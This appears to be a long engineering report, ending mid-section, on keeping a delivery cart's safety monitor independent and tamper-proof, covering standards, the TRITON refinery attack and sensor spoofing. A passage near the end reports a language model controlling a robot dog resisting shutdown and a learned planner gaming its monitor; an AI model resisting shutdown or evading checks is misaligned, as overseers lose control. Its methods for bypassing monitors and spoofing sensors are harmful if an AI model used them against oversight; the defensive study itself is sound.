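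The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008), an older edition of the US rules, requires a rocket's flight termination system to work independently of everything else on the rocket. No single failure may prevent it from working, or set it off in a way that endangers the public. Its redundant parts must be electrically and mechanically separate, and mounted so that whatever destroys one does not disable the other. The termination system may share a component with another system only if the launch company shows that this does not reduce the termination system's reliability. It may also share connections that it needs, for example to shut down an engine or send data to the ground.

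The required reliability is 0.999 with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row, so companies have to rely on analysis and component tests.

Traditionally, an officer on the ground sent the destruct command by radio. Newer systems issue the command automatically on board, which removes the radio link but puts the monitor on the vehicle it may have to destroy. The supplier's package Schweiger describes therefore has its own tracking unit, batteries and explosives. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges use, has chapters on these autonomous units and sets separate software requirements for partitioned systems.

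On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on April 20, 2023, an autonomous system issued a destruct command when the rocket left its planned path. The vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk said it took nearly a minute. SpaceX upgraded the system, and the 63 corrective actions that followed the flight included more analysis and testing of it.

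On the first flight, the monitor made the right decision, but its command did not take effect in time. Independence could not have helped, because the weak point came after the decision. On the second flight, in November 2023, a fire cut communication between the spacecraft's flight computers, and its engines shut down. Independence helped here because the safety system still worked after the computers had lost contact. It detected that the vehicle had broken a mission rule and destroyed it.

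The cart has a similar weak point in its brakes. If the planner and the fallback controller use the same pair, worn pads can both cause the danger and prevent the fallback controller from stopping the cart in time. In normal driving, the planner could use the motors to slow the cart and leave the spring brakes to the fallback controller. Those brakes would then wear very little, but they would need a proof test every morning, like the shut-off path in E-Gas.

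### What the standards require

Under IEC 61508, if engineers have not developed the ordinary control system to the safety standard, they must keep the safety system separate and independent from it, and they may not claim that the control system has dangerous failures less than once in 100,000 hours. If programs with different safety requirements run on the same computer, all of them must meet the strictest requirement, unless the engineers can show that the programs cannot disturb each other's memory or timing. A learned planner could not meet such a requirement, so it can share a computer with the monitor only if the engineers can show that it cannot disturb the monitor's memory or timing.

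IEC 61511 applies these principles to chemical plants and similar sites. A control system that does not meet the standard must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. The two may share a device whose failure would both create a danger and disable the protection, but only if analysis shows the remaining risk is acceptable. Jamal and Daniels, in *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, conclude that full, unrestricted integration does not comply, although people in the industry disagree about how much separation is enough.

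ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes between *freedom from interference* and *independence*. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part does not spread to another, for example by overwriting its memory or delaying it. Independence also requires that no single cause, such as a lost power supply, can make both parts fail. Designers who want to divide a strict requirement between two parts, each built to a lower grade, must show that the parts are independent. A hypervisor can provide freedom from interference between a monitor and a controller on the same computer, but both still stop if that computer loses power.

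None of the three standards requires a separate chip in every case. Koopman's *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014) is stricter and calls for the monitor to run on separate hardware. His article on single points of failure quotes the engineer Kopetz, who holds that nobody can eliminate every correlated failure between two systems on one chip. The standards let a company argue that the remaining correlation is small enough. For the cart, making that argument would probably cost more than adding a microcontroller.

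### When a separate monitor has too little information

The cart's planner tracks people and predicts where they will walk, while a separate monitor with one range sensor measures only distances. The monitor may trip for someone who is about to step aside, or trip too late for someone walking quickly towards the cart. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) reports a view from research on autonomous aircraft that engineers should integrate monitors with the system and give them access to all of it, instead of separating them.

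This is a serious objection, because false trips lead people to switch monitors off. But full integration would bring back the original problem by making the data link a shared part. If the monitor used the planner's list of objects to avoid stopping for plastic bags, it would also fail to stop for the person in the dark coat, whom the planner had listed as a shadow. If 5% of the planner's dangerous failures came with false data that kept the monitor from tripping, the rate of harm would return to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, even with separate chips, sensors and batteries.

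Koopman's design pattern suggests a compromise in which the monitor may read data the controller uses but must be able to stop the device whatever the controller does, for example through a hardware line that resets the controller and moves the throttle to a safe position. On the cart, it would also help to let the planner's data make the monitor trip earlier, but never later. The monitor would normally trip when its own sensor reads 3.9 metres, but would trip at 7.1 metres if the planner reports that a person is walking towards the cart. If the report is late or missing, the 3.9-metre limit still applies.

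*Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) describes a test set-up for automatic emergency braking in which the braking software and its monitor run on separate chips. The monitor reads the software's internal values through a debugging port. It checks, among other things, that the collision warning is on whenever the software is in any of its three braking stages. A monitor that measured only speed and distance could not detect a violation of this rule. However, instructions had to be added to the braking software to send out its internal values. If that software stops or sends wrong values, the monitor needs other information to determine when to act.

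If the planner's data can only tighten the limit, it can't reduce false trips, and it could add some when the planner reports people who aren't there. The monitor could avoid some false trips by measuring more for itself. If each range reading is accurate to about 3 cm, two readings 0.4 seconds apart give a person's approach speed to within roughly 0.1 m/s. The monitor could then apply the 7.1-metre limit only to people who are approaching, without depending on the planner. The extra code also needs verification, so this works only for quantities that are simple to calculate.

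The monitor can also send the planner the limit now in force and the remaining margin. The planner can then slow down before the monitor trips, and so pass people on a narrow pavement without an emergency stop. The monitor should send these figures without waiting for a reply, so that a frozen planner cannot hold it up. The connection also needs electrical isolation, so that a short circuit in the planner's computer cannot damage the monitor. These measures deal with accidental faults, but an intruder who controls the planner would also look for any message that could change the monitor's settings.

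## Keeping the controller and intruders from altering the monitor

If the cart's monitor accepts new settings from the planner, an intruder who has taken over the planner can set the trip distance to zero before doing anything else. So for attacks, the fraction of dangerous planner failures that also disable the monitor, β, is 1. The formula for harm then no longer depends on the monitor's own miss rate, so a better sensor would not help, and the cart is about as dangerous as it would be with no monitor.

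A monitor that misses 1% of the dangers a cart happens to meet protects less well against attacks, even if an intruder cannot alter it. Isolation limits the intruder to the cases the monitor misses, but the intruder can find out what those are, such as a person lying below the sensor's beam, and wait for one to occur.

One flaw in the planners' software could also let an intruder take over all 1,000 carts in the same minute, whereas accidental failures happen at scattered times and places. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, cites recent evidence of fleet-wide vulnerabilities in consumer robots. It also describes an internet-wide scan showing that outsiders could reach some robots' sensors and motors, and even move the robots. A robot with a compromised controller may move abnormally while its high-level logic looks normal, so a monitor should not rely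 on the planner's reports of what the cart is doing.

### Three conditions from computer security

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on a similar problem. People with different security clearances were sharing computers, and any of them might write a program to seize control of the machine. Manufacturers had assumed that violations would be accidental, so the existing controls were there "to contain accidents or errors". In this report's terms, these controls provided some independence but little tamper isolation.

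Anderson recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

1. It is always invoked.
2. It is tamper-proof.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The US government's catalogue of security controls still lists these conditions in nearly the same words (CSF Tools, *AC-25*), but none of its standard baselines requires a reference monitor.

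The cart meets the first condition only if the monitor can block every command that would turn the wheels. If the planner, the charging software and a maintenance port can all send commands to the motor drive, a monitor that inspects only the planner's commands will miss those from the other two. An earlier drone monitor called DATUM had a similar weakness. It checked commands from the ground before the flight software received them, but Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that an attacker who had taken over other software on the drone could send commands around it. They moved the network software into its own partition under seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that partitions cannot interfere with each other, so that commands from the ground have to pass through the monitor. Their design, built for simulated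 drones, still assumes that the attacker has not compromised the flight software.

Placing the check close to the hardware leaves fewer ways to bypass it. *M2MON* (2021) describes a reference monitor for unmanned vehicles that watches the data passing between the software and devices such as motors and satellite-navigation receivers. Attacks with different starting points, such as a malicious command or a false position signal, have to pass through this interface to affect the vehicle's movement.

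Anderson also treats any program that may run without the check as part of the security mechanism, so the program has to meet the other two conditions. The circuit that limits the cart's speed while the technician's key disables the distance check therefore needs the same protection and testing as the monitor.

To make the monitor tamper-proof, the designers have to protect everything its decision depends on, including its program, its trip distance, its clock and the code that reads incoming messages. One incoming message is the planner's warning that a person is walking towards the cart, which the designers can reduce to a single on/off wire. The monitor trips at 7.1 metres when the wire is on and at 3.9 metres when it is off. An intruder who holds the wire off removes the extra distance but cannot reduce the trip distance below 3.9 metres. Holding it on makes the cart stop more often,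 which is a nuisance and might tempt staff to override the monitor, but does not cause the cart to hit anyone.

Anderson illustrates the third condition with a Honeywell computer whose operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. The operating system also suspended its memory checks while doing work on a user's behalf, and testers had broken into it several times. Attempted break-ins can't replace analysis, because testers may fail even when the system is insecure. The cart's distance check compares a reading with 0.3*v* + *v*²/3 and might need a few hundred lines of code, including those for its sensor. A wireless connection would probably add far more code, so it belongs on another chip.

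### Six protections and what each one stops

Designers can combine several protections, since each stops a different route to the monitor or around it.

| Protection | How it works on the cart | What it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole authority over the power and brake lines | Only the monitor can close the relay that powers the motors and holds the spring brakes open | A planner that ignores a trip |
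| Write-protected program memory | The program and trip distance sit in memory that nothing can change while the cart is in service | Lasting changes made through a bug in the monitor's code |
| Physical key switch | Reprogramming needs a wire that only a key on the cart can connect | Reprogramming over the network while the key is off |
| Signed updates | The monitor installs only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature | Programs from anyone without the signing key |
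| One-way link | The monitor has a light source and the planner's computer has a light sensor | Messages to the monitor over that link |
| Tamper sensing | Fine conductive tracks surround the monitor's board, and the brakes close if one breaks | Someone opening the case and altering the board unnoticed |

The relay should stay closed only while the monitor sends it a steady series of pulses. If a constant voltage were enough, a monitor that froze with its output on would leave the motors powered.

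The manufacturer uses a private key to calculate a digital signature from the program, and the monitor checks it with a related public key, which cannot produce new signatures. If an intruder changes even one instruction, the check fails. The monitor should also reject programs older than its current one, or an intruder could reinstall a correctly signed version with a known flaw. Secure boot repeats the signature check whenever the device starts. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in humanoid robots, lists secure boot as a hardware defence, along with conductive meshes that leave lasting evidence of tampering and can trigger a safe mode. The safe mode should not cut power to a robot that has to balance.

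The one-way link lets the monitor report its limit and remaining margin without opening a path in the other direction. A firewall could also block incoming messages, but an intruder might reconfigure it. Software can't reverse the link, because the receiving end has only a light sensor, which can't emit light. The link also gives the monitor the electrical isolation it needs.

One incoming message has to loosen the monitor's limit. It is the remote operator's approval of a single slow pass, for example past a plastic bag, and it arrives through the planner's network link. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warns that the protocols used in industrial control often do not protect against counterfeit messages or repeats of genuine ones. The cart can guard against both in four steps:

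1. After the trip, the monitor sends the operator a new random number.
2. The operator's system signs the approval together with that number.
3. A second small chip on the cart checks the signature and the number, which keeps this code out of the distance check.
4. The monitor allows one pass and discards the number.

An intruder could still send the operator false pictures of an empty pavement, so the pass has to be safe even if the operator approves it by mistake. The monitor therefore enforces the 0.5 m/s limit itself. At that speed the cart has only 50 joules of kinetic energy.

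### The TRITON attack of 2017

Much like the cart's monitor, a refinery's safety controllers watch the process and shut it down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017, intruders installed malware, now called TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) names the refinery, but a few months later Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

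The controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the process, and their redundant processors checked each other. This protected them well against accidental faults, but intruders could still reach them. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network to the plant's operating network and then to the safety system. The refinery had a firewall between the office and the plant, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the zone around it was badly configured. Jeffries and colleagues add that the refinery had not properly separated the safety network.

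The controllers also had a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, explains that the malware could install itself only when the key was in the "PROGRAM" position. The refinery had left controllers open to reprogramming. Operators saw alarms from these controllers during the attack but dismissed them because procedures required acknowledging such alarms only once a day.

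On June 2, the malware accidentally shut down one controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted operations a week later. The intruders then had two more months of access. On August 4, six controllers started a safety shutdown, and this time investigators found the malware. The refinery was shut down for another ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

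The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the TRITON malware was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal. The malware failed because its bugs made the programs in the redundant processors fail a comparison with each other, so the controllers went to their safe state. A kind of check that catches broken hardware had exposed an attack, which is a good argument for fail-safe design, but better-written malware might have passed the check. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), which calls TRITON HatMan, assumed that the malware worked fully because its creators might already have fixed the bugs.

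According to ICS-CERT, a process that is working correctly will keep working after its safety system is disabled, and the damage comes when the process also goes wrong. On the cart, an intruder could disable the monitor in March without anyone noticing until the planner made a dangerous mistake in June. A proof test each morning with an object in front of the sensor would reveal a missing distance check, but not one that an intruder had programmed to fail only on command.

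The official reports also show how three of the protections in the table can fall short:

- *Write protection.* The intruders could not change the controllers' stored program, but they changed the copy running in working memory. The cart's monitor should run its program directly from the protected memory, on a chip that refuses to run instructions from anywhere else.
- *The key switch.* Once the malware was in place, its communication with the intruders worked in any key position. Turning the key back would therefore not have locked them out. Plants also need to reprogram their controllers from time to time, so the key cannot stay off for good.
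- *Signed updates.* Later models accept only signed programs, but the signing credentials sit on the engineers' programming workstation. An intruder who controls the workstation can use them, so ICS-CERT calls this a stop-gap at best. The cart's manufacturer should keep its private key on a machine that never connects to a network.

The key would probably have been the cheapest way to prevent the attack. The Canadian alert repeats the manufacturer's advice to remove and secure it, and the FBI recommends regular audits of who holds such keys. For the cart fleet, a 15-minute visit to each of 1,000 carts would take 250 working hours per update, and the designers have to weigh that time when they decide what may connect to a network.

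The refinery missed a chance to find the intruders after its first shutdown. Jeffries and colleagues report that the safety system's support staff did not initially recognise a security problem, and that the refinery called in specialists only after repeated failures. If a cart's monitor trips and nobody can find an obstacle or a broken part, the technician should save the monitor's memory before restarting it, since a restart may erase the only evidence. The records should also be kept where intruders cannot read them. After the August shutdown, the attackers again broke into a file server at the refinery to learn how the refinery had responded.

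The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its employees, though the charges are unproven. According to the Department of Justice, the group later researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

### What insiders, suppliers and physical access still defeat

Signatures show who approved a command or program, but an approved command can still do harm. Amorim and colleagues include a disgruntled employee among their possible attackers. Such a person might order a drone to open its parachute while it is climbing. The documentation of one widely used flight program forbids this, but the program did not enforce the rule. On the cart, a manager with the right credentials might shorten the trip distance to one metre to speed up deliveries. The monitor can refuse any distance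 below the one it needs to stop, whoever has signed the change. For a new monitor program, the manufacturer can require signatures from two people, which stops one insider but not two who cooperate.

A supplier can deliver compromised software without knowing it. A second indictment in the same US announcement alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates from makers of industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014, and that they infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. A signature check does not help if intruders alter a program before the supplier signs it. Anderson worried about the same problem in 1972, because the manufacturer's own staff could leave a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls, in software the Air Force could not fully inspect. The study proposed putting the security functions into a few small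 modules, having vetted people write them in a secure environment, and checking the tools that turn their code into a working program. This is practical for a monitor of a few hundred lines. The cart's maker could also have two teams build the program from the same source code on unrelated computers and compare the results, which would expose a compromised build machine but not a trap door in the source.

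Malware can reach a monitor that has no network connection through a technician's laptop or memory stick. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, entered isolated networks on removable drives, as Jeffries and colleagues note. Technicians therefore need a laptop that they use only for the monitors, and should scan any drive before connecting it.

Anderson's reference monitor assumes physical security. A refinery can lock its controllers in a cabinet, but the cart operates on public pavements, where someone with tools could run a wire around the relay in a few minutes. The conductive tracks protect the monitor's board but not the cable to the brakes. Physical tampering affects only one cart at a time, provided that a stolen cart contains nothing that could be used against the others. If the whole fleet used the same password for remote approvals, a thief who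 extracted it could send false approvals to all 1,000 carts. If approvals were signed instead, the thief would find only a public key, which can't be used to forge them.

Jeffries and colleagues also recommend layers that intruders cannot easily reprogram, such as relief valves and safety logic built from relays. The cart's designers could gear the motors so they cannot drive it faster than 3 m/s on level ground, and connect a bumper switch directly to the brake line. The bumper would help stop a compromised cart from continuing to push against a person it had hit, though it would not prevent the first contact. None of these measures would help much if an intruder left the monitor untouched and falsified the distances it measures.

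### When the controller itself interferes

The planner can interfere with the monitor even without an intruder. If the monitor relied on the planner to report docking, a planner that learns from experience to complete more deliveries might also learn that the cart stops less often when it sends that report. It could learn this without any representation of what the monitor is for.

Models that control robots through language and code may have more ways to interfere with their monitors. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes similar behaviour in Palisade's earlier tests, which did not involve a robot, to ambiguous instructions, but does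 not rule out self-preservation.

Which explanation is correct matters to whoever trains or instructs the model, but a stop that bypasses the controller works either way. When the monitor opens the cart's relay, the motors lose power whether the planner has misread its instructions, is avoiding shutdown or is under an intruder's control.

A remote operator's stop order does not yet have this property, because it reaches the cart through the planner's network link and the planner could discard it. The designers can instead have the operator's system send a signed permission to drive, valid for perhaps ten minutes, and have the monitor stop the cart when the permission runs out. The planner could not forge a permission, and blocking one would only stop the cart sooner. However, the cart would also stop whenever it lost its connection for that long, and an operator who needed an immediate stop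 would still depend on the planner or on someone beside the cart.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that a mechanism that decides on an AI system's actions must sit outside that system's authority. Whether every route to an action passes through the mechanism depends on the installation, as with Wan and colleagues' proof. The cart's designers should therefore list the planner's accounts and permissions as well as its wires. If the planner can file a maintenance request for a technician to turn the key, the technician should confirm the request with a person first.

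## Giving the monitor measurements that an attacker cannot falsify

Even if nobody can alter the cart's monitor or bypass its relay, an attacker who can falsify the readings from the monitor's range sensor can cause a collision. If a person is standing 4.0 metres ahead and the sensor reads 9.0, the monitor correctly calculates that a cart with nine clear metres may keep going. If the reading stays wrong, the cart hits the person at full speed.

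*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, defines *spoofing* as presenting a sensor with false but physically plausible signals, and *jamming* as blocking the real ones. Jamming is easier for the monitor to handle because it can stop the cart when readings disappear, but it has no such warning when readings are spoofed.

More sensors help if the attacker can't reach them all. If three range sensors read 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 metres, the monitor can take the middle value, which is within 10 cm of the true distance. With only two sensors, reading 4.0 and 9.0, the monitor cannot determine whether the attacker has lengthened one reading or shortened the other. The cart may then stop needlessly if the monitor uses the shorter reading, or hit somebody if it uses the longer one.

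In general, the monitor needs 2*q* + 1 readings of a quantity to tolerate *q* corrupted ones. An attacker can make all *q* false readings agree, so the monitor needs at least *q* + 1 correct ones to outnumber them. Tolerating two corrupted sensors therefore requires five sensors in total.

### How many corrupted measurements a monitor can tolerate

Few devices have five sensors for the same quantity, but a monitor can also combine different measurements. Successive range readings give both the cart's distance from a wall and its speed towards it, while wheel sensors give only the speed. Engineers call a system *observable* if its readings over a short period, together with a model of how it moves, are enough to work out its state. It is *2q-sparse observable* if the remaining channels are still enough after any 2*q* measurement channels are removed.

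A cart with two range sensors and ten wheel sensors fails this test for *q* = 1, because its distance from the wall can't be determined without the range sensors. Even with twelve sensors, it can't tolerate a single corrupted one. Adding a third range sensor would fix this.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances traffic between cells and a Simplex monitor hands control to a verified fallback before a cell overloads. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can own. For measurements without noise, the paper proves that a monitor that trips only when the network has really left its normal operating region can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted channels if and only if the network is 2*q*-sparse observable.

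The condition is sufficient because the monitor can then work out the true state despite the false readings. The following argument shows why it is necessary:

1. If the system is not 2*q*-sparse observable, it has a safe course and an unsafe course whose true readings differ on at most 2*q* channels.
2. The system follows the unsafe course. The attacker controls half of those channels and makes them show what they would show on the safe course.
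3. The readings now conflict with the unsafe course on *q* channels and with the safe course on the other *q*.
4. Either course could therefore be the real one, with *q* corrupted channels. Since the monitor may not trip on the safe course, it cannot trip on the unsafe one.

With two range sensors, the choice is between 4.0 and 9.0 metres. More computing power or a better detection program would not help, because the same readings fit both courses. The argument assumes that the primary controller can put the system on the unsafe course. In a six-cell example, the controller could not do so when it had only one or two ways to act on the network.

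A monitor can stay safe without the condition if its designers accept unnecessary trips. It checks every state that could explain the readings if at most *q* channels are corrupted, and trips if any of those states is too close to the limit. For the cart with two range sensors, this means acting on the shorter reading. Al-Eryani simulated an attack in which a load deviation of 1 meant overload. A monitor using this rule tripped at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58. A monitor that used whichever possible state suited the attacker never tripped, and the deviation reached 52.9.

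The monitor also needs only enough information to tell which side of the safety boundary the device is on. The cart's distance check doesn't use its position on the map, so a false satellite position cannot defeat that check. Al-Eryani proves that the condition then has to hold only for the quantity that defines safety. The example network tolerated one corrupted channel when the limit covered all six cells, two when it covered a single cell and three when it applied to the total load. A limit on three of the cells brought no improvement. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had already used a related condition, which allows uncertainty about the state as long as it doesn't affect the safety limits.

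### What a few trusted measurements change

The network also has counters inside its base stations, which someone who owns only handsets cannot falsify. Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate with six handset channels and different numbers of these trusted counters:

| Trusted counters | Tolerated if any channel might be false | Tolerated if the monitor knows the counters are sound |
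| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

A monitor with three counters can tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two if it knows that the counters can be trusted. Three counters are enough to work out the state, so the monitor can ignore the handsets even if the attacker has corrupted all of them. Two counters are not enough, and knowing that they can be trusted does not let the monitor tolerate any more corrupted channels.

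One trusted range sensor would meet this threshold for the cart's distance check, since it gives both distance and approach speed. Protecting one good sensor is therefore probably a better use of resources than adding untrusted ones.

Real measurements contain noise, in which an attacker can hide a small falsification. If the noise has a known maximum *v*, the monitor needs a gap between the point up to which the primary controller should keep control and the point where the monitor trips:

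gap ≥ 2*v*/γ

Here γ measures how strongly a change in the safety quantity affects the channels that remain after removing any 2*q* of them. A single trusted range sensor has a γ of 1, so if it is accurate to 3 cm, the gap must be at least 6 cm. With a smaller gap, the monitor would sometimes trip unnecessarily.

Designers should calculate γ as well as run the exact observability test. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from data, an error of about 0.14% wrongly increased the test's result from one tolerable corrupted channel to three, but changed γ by only about 1%.

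The numbers in the table come from a simplified model of six cells, and the theorem assumes that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout. The argument about identical readings applies equally to a vehicle, but the vehicle's designers would have to calculate their own numbers.

### Experiments with drones

A common defence compares each reading with what a model of the device predicts and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of legged robots, standard detectors of this kind catch only 35% to 75% of false-data attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and fewer if the attacker partly knows the model. If that false-alarm rate applied to each of the cart's ten scans a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

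*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that does not need to identify the false reading. The test drone had two measurements each of position and velocity along each of two axes, eight in all, and the filter was designed for at most one of them being false. It calculated every state consistent with at least seven of the eight, then chose the command closest to the planner's that was safe for all those states. If no such command existed, it ordered the drone to stop moving.

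The drone flew around a square path inside a 6 by 6 metre boundary while the team falsified one position measurement in four ways. An ordinary safety filter let it cross the boundary in three of the four tests. The new filter brought it back inside and kept it there, although in one test it flew more cautiously near one side. The two sets of measurements were copies of the same estimate, and the team changed one in software, so the tests support the calculation but do not show that real sensors would be independent.

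Satellite navigation is harder to protect because one attack can affect every receiver in an area. Drones in a swarm can compare their reported positions with the distances they measure between each other. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, point out that if an attacker shifts every position by the same amount, the reported positions still match the measured distances. In their simulations, one such check flagged the shift only 1.7% of the time, less than its intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding drones would not help, because the attacker would corrupt their positions too.

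Comparing satellite positions with each drone's own motion sensors revealed the attack, but not where the swarm really was. Giving some drones an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, let the other drones work out their positions with a median error of 0.39 metres after the attack had moved the swarm by about 10 metres. However, a slow attack can go unnoticed because it resembles a reference's gradual drift, and detection fell from 100% to 17% when 10% of the references failed together.

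*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses a physical trace that the attacker can't remove. A satellite is so far away that its signal crosses a swarm as an almost flat wave, whereas the wave from a nearby transmitter is slightly curved. Sixteen simulated drones used this difference to detect the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight, and in every period during a turn with precise receivers. An earlier countermeasure had detected it in at most 5%. A swarm that suspects spoofing could therefore turn to check, if it has room.

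### Genuine signals that mislead

Authentication can show that a signal came from the right source. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar chip designed to send laser pulses in pairs, with random spacing and relative brightness, and to accept only echoes that match. In a test against an attack that can erase a pedestrian from the lidar's picture, every measurement failed without the check, and 73% succeeded with it. The check was applied to recorded data from an indoor test, so the chip has yet to do this live.

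This does not help when the attacker sends the lidar's own pulses back to it. A roadside mirror can do this without electronics. The lidar measures the pulse's travel time correctly, but the driving software assumes the light travelled in a straight line and places an object where there is none.

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for physical signs of a reflection instead. The phantom's points all lie in directions that pass through the mirror, appear behind an opaque surface, and are unusually dim. On nine recordings of a real car driving past a mirror, the program removed 96% of the phantom's points and only 483 of 22.9 million others. In simulation, the phantom stopped an undefended car in all 20 runs. In five more runs with a second car following, the second car hit the first every time. With the program running, no car stopped or crashed.

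The cart's monitor should probably not use such a filter, because a mistake could remove a real person from the sensor data. When a simulated pedestrian stood beside a phantom, the program removed up to 7% of the pedestrian's points. It also holds back suspicious points for about 0.6 seconds longer than the rest, which would add 1.8 metres to the cart's stopping distance in those directions. For the cart, stopping unnecessarily is a smaller risk than hitting someone. A car in traffic has more to gain from the filter, because unnecessary stops caused the simulated crashes.

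Sometimes an attacker creates a real problem instead of falsifying measurements. In Al-Eryani's network, an attacker's handsets can create heavy traffic and report it truthfully, so every security check passes and the monitor trips correctly. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per period, but with five, the load exceeded what it could control. The fallback needed more capacity, and better measurements would not have helped.

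### Forcing the device to stop

Anyone can stop the cart by standing in front of it. More generally, Al-Eryani shows that an attacker who can push a system to its trip point can trip any monitor of this kind at will. This is a *denial of service*, an attack that makes a device unavailable. It is usually better than an undetected collision, but it lets the attacker choose when and where the device stops.

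Designers should check whether each safe state is still safe when an attacker chooses when to trigger it. A drone that lands immediately could come down beside a thief. A cart could stop in a doorway during an evacuation, so it might need a way to move aside at very low speed with the monitor still on. If every cart stops when satellite signals are doubtful, one transmitter could block the pavements across a district. An attacker might also trigger the monitor repeatedly to get staff to switch it off. Records showing that monitors stopped many carts in one place would help staff recognise an attack.

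### Which sensors to reserve for the monitor

A sensor that looks at the outside world can never be fully trusted, because someone can change what is in front of it. *From bits to atoms* describes attacks on range, depth, inertial, satellite and touch sensors. Designers can still favour measurements that an attacker can falsify only by getting close to one cart or opening it up.

| Measurement | What an attacker would need | Use by the cart's monitor |
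| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel speed | Usually access to the inside of one cart | Reserve a sensor for the cart's own speed |
| Distance ahead | Usually a position near one cart | Reserve two sensors of different types |
| Inertial sensor | Usually a position near one cart | Check for a locked wheel that reads zero while the cart slides |
| Satellite position | A transmitter that may reach many carts | Never rely on it alone |
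| The planner's list of objects | Control of the planner | Use it only to trip earlier |

The reserved sensors should connect directly to the monitor, since an intruder could alter readings that pass through the planner's computer. They must also provide every measurement the safety checks need. Wheel speed and distance are enough for the stopping calculation, but the check for forbidden areas also needs the cart's position.

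*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends comparing satellite positions with inertial sensors or cameras, but notes that inertial estimates drift. The cart's monitor could instead count wheel turns and measure changes of direction from a known starting point at the depot. If the error is 1% of the distance travelled, it reaches 10 metres after a kilometre, so the monitor would then have to keep the cart at least 10 metres from a railway crossing.

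Intuition is a poor guide to placing sensors in a larger system. In Al-Eryani's ring of six cells, the network tolerated two corrupted channels when the trusted counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Another layout could give the opposite result. Designers should list the changes in state that could affect safety, work out which sensors would reveal each one, and choose the smallest set of sensors that reveals them all.

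For the cart, two range sensors reserved for the monitor seem enough if it always acts on the shorter reading. The case for adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote among the three is stronger for a driverless car on a fast road, where a needless stop can cause a crash.

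## Deciding what may connect to a network

The cart's monitor has its own range sensors and a direct line to the brakes, so it needs no network connection to stop the cart for a person. A connection is still useful for other things. An operator can stop the cart from a distance or advise it when it is stuck, engineers can update its software and find out why it stopped, and an alarm from one cart can warn the rest of the fleet. Each use also gives intruders a possible route to the cart or makes the cart rely on equipment that may fail, so the designers should decide on each one separately.

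### Why the decision to stop has to stay on the cart

A server can run larger models than the cart's own computer, so designers might want it to decide when the cart should stop. If the server's answer takes half a second to arrive, the cart travels another 1.5 metres at full speed, and its stopping distance rises from 3.9 to 5.4 metres. If a person is walking towards it, the cart needs a sensor range of 9.3 metres instead of 7.1. If the designers left the trip distance at 3.9 metres, the cart would hit a standing person at about 2.1 m/s. To stop within 3.9 metres despite the delay, the cart could go no faster than 2.4 m/s.

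Half a second is also optimistic for a crowded mobile network. A two-second wait would raise the stopping distance to 9.9 metres. Some answers would never arrive, so the designers have no worst-case delay to put into the formula.

A remote stop order is still useful for dangers that develop more slowly, such as a fire further along the street. If the order can only stop a cart, an intruder who stole an operator's password could halt carts but not drive them into anyone.

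### Heartbeat links

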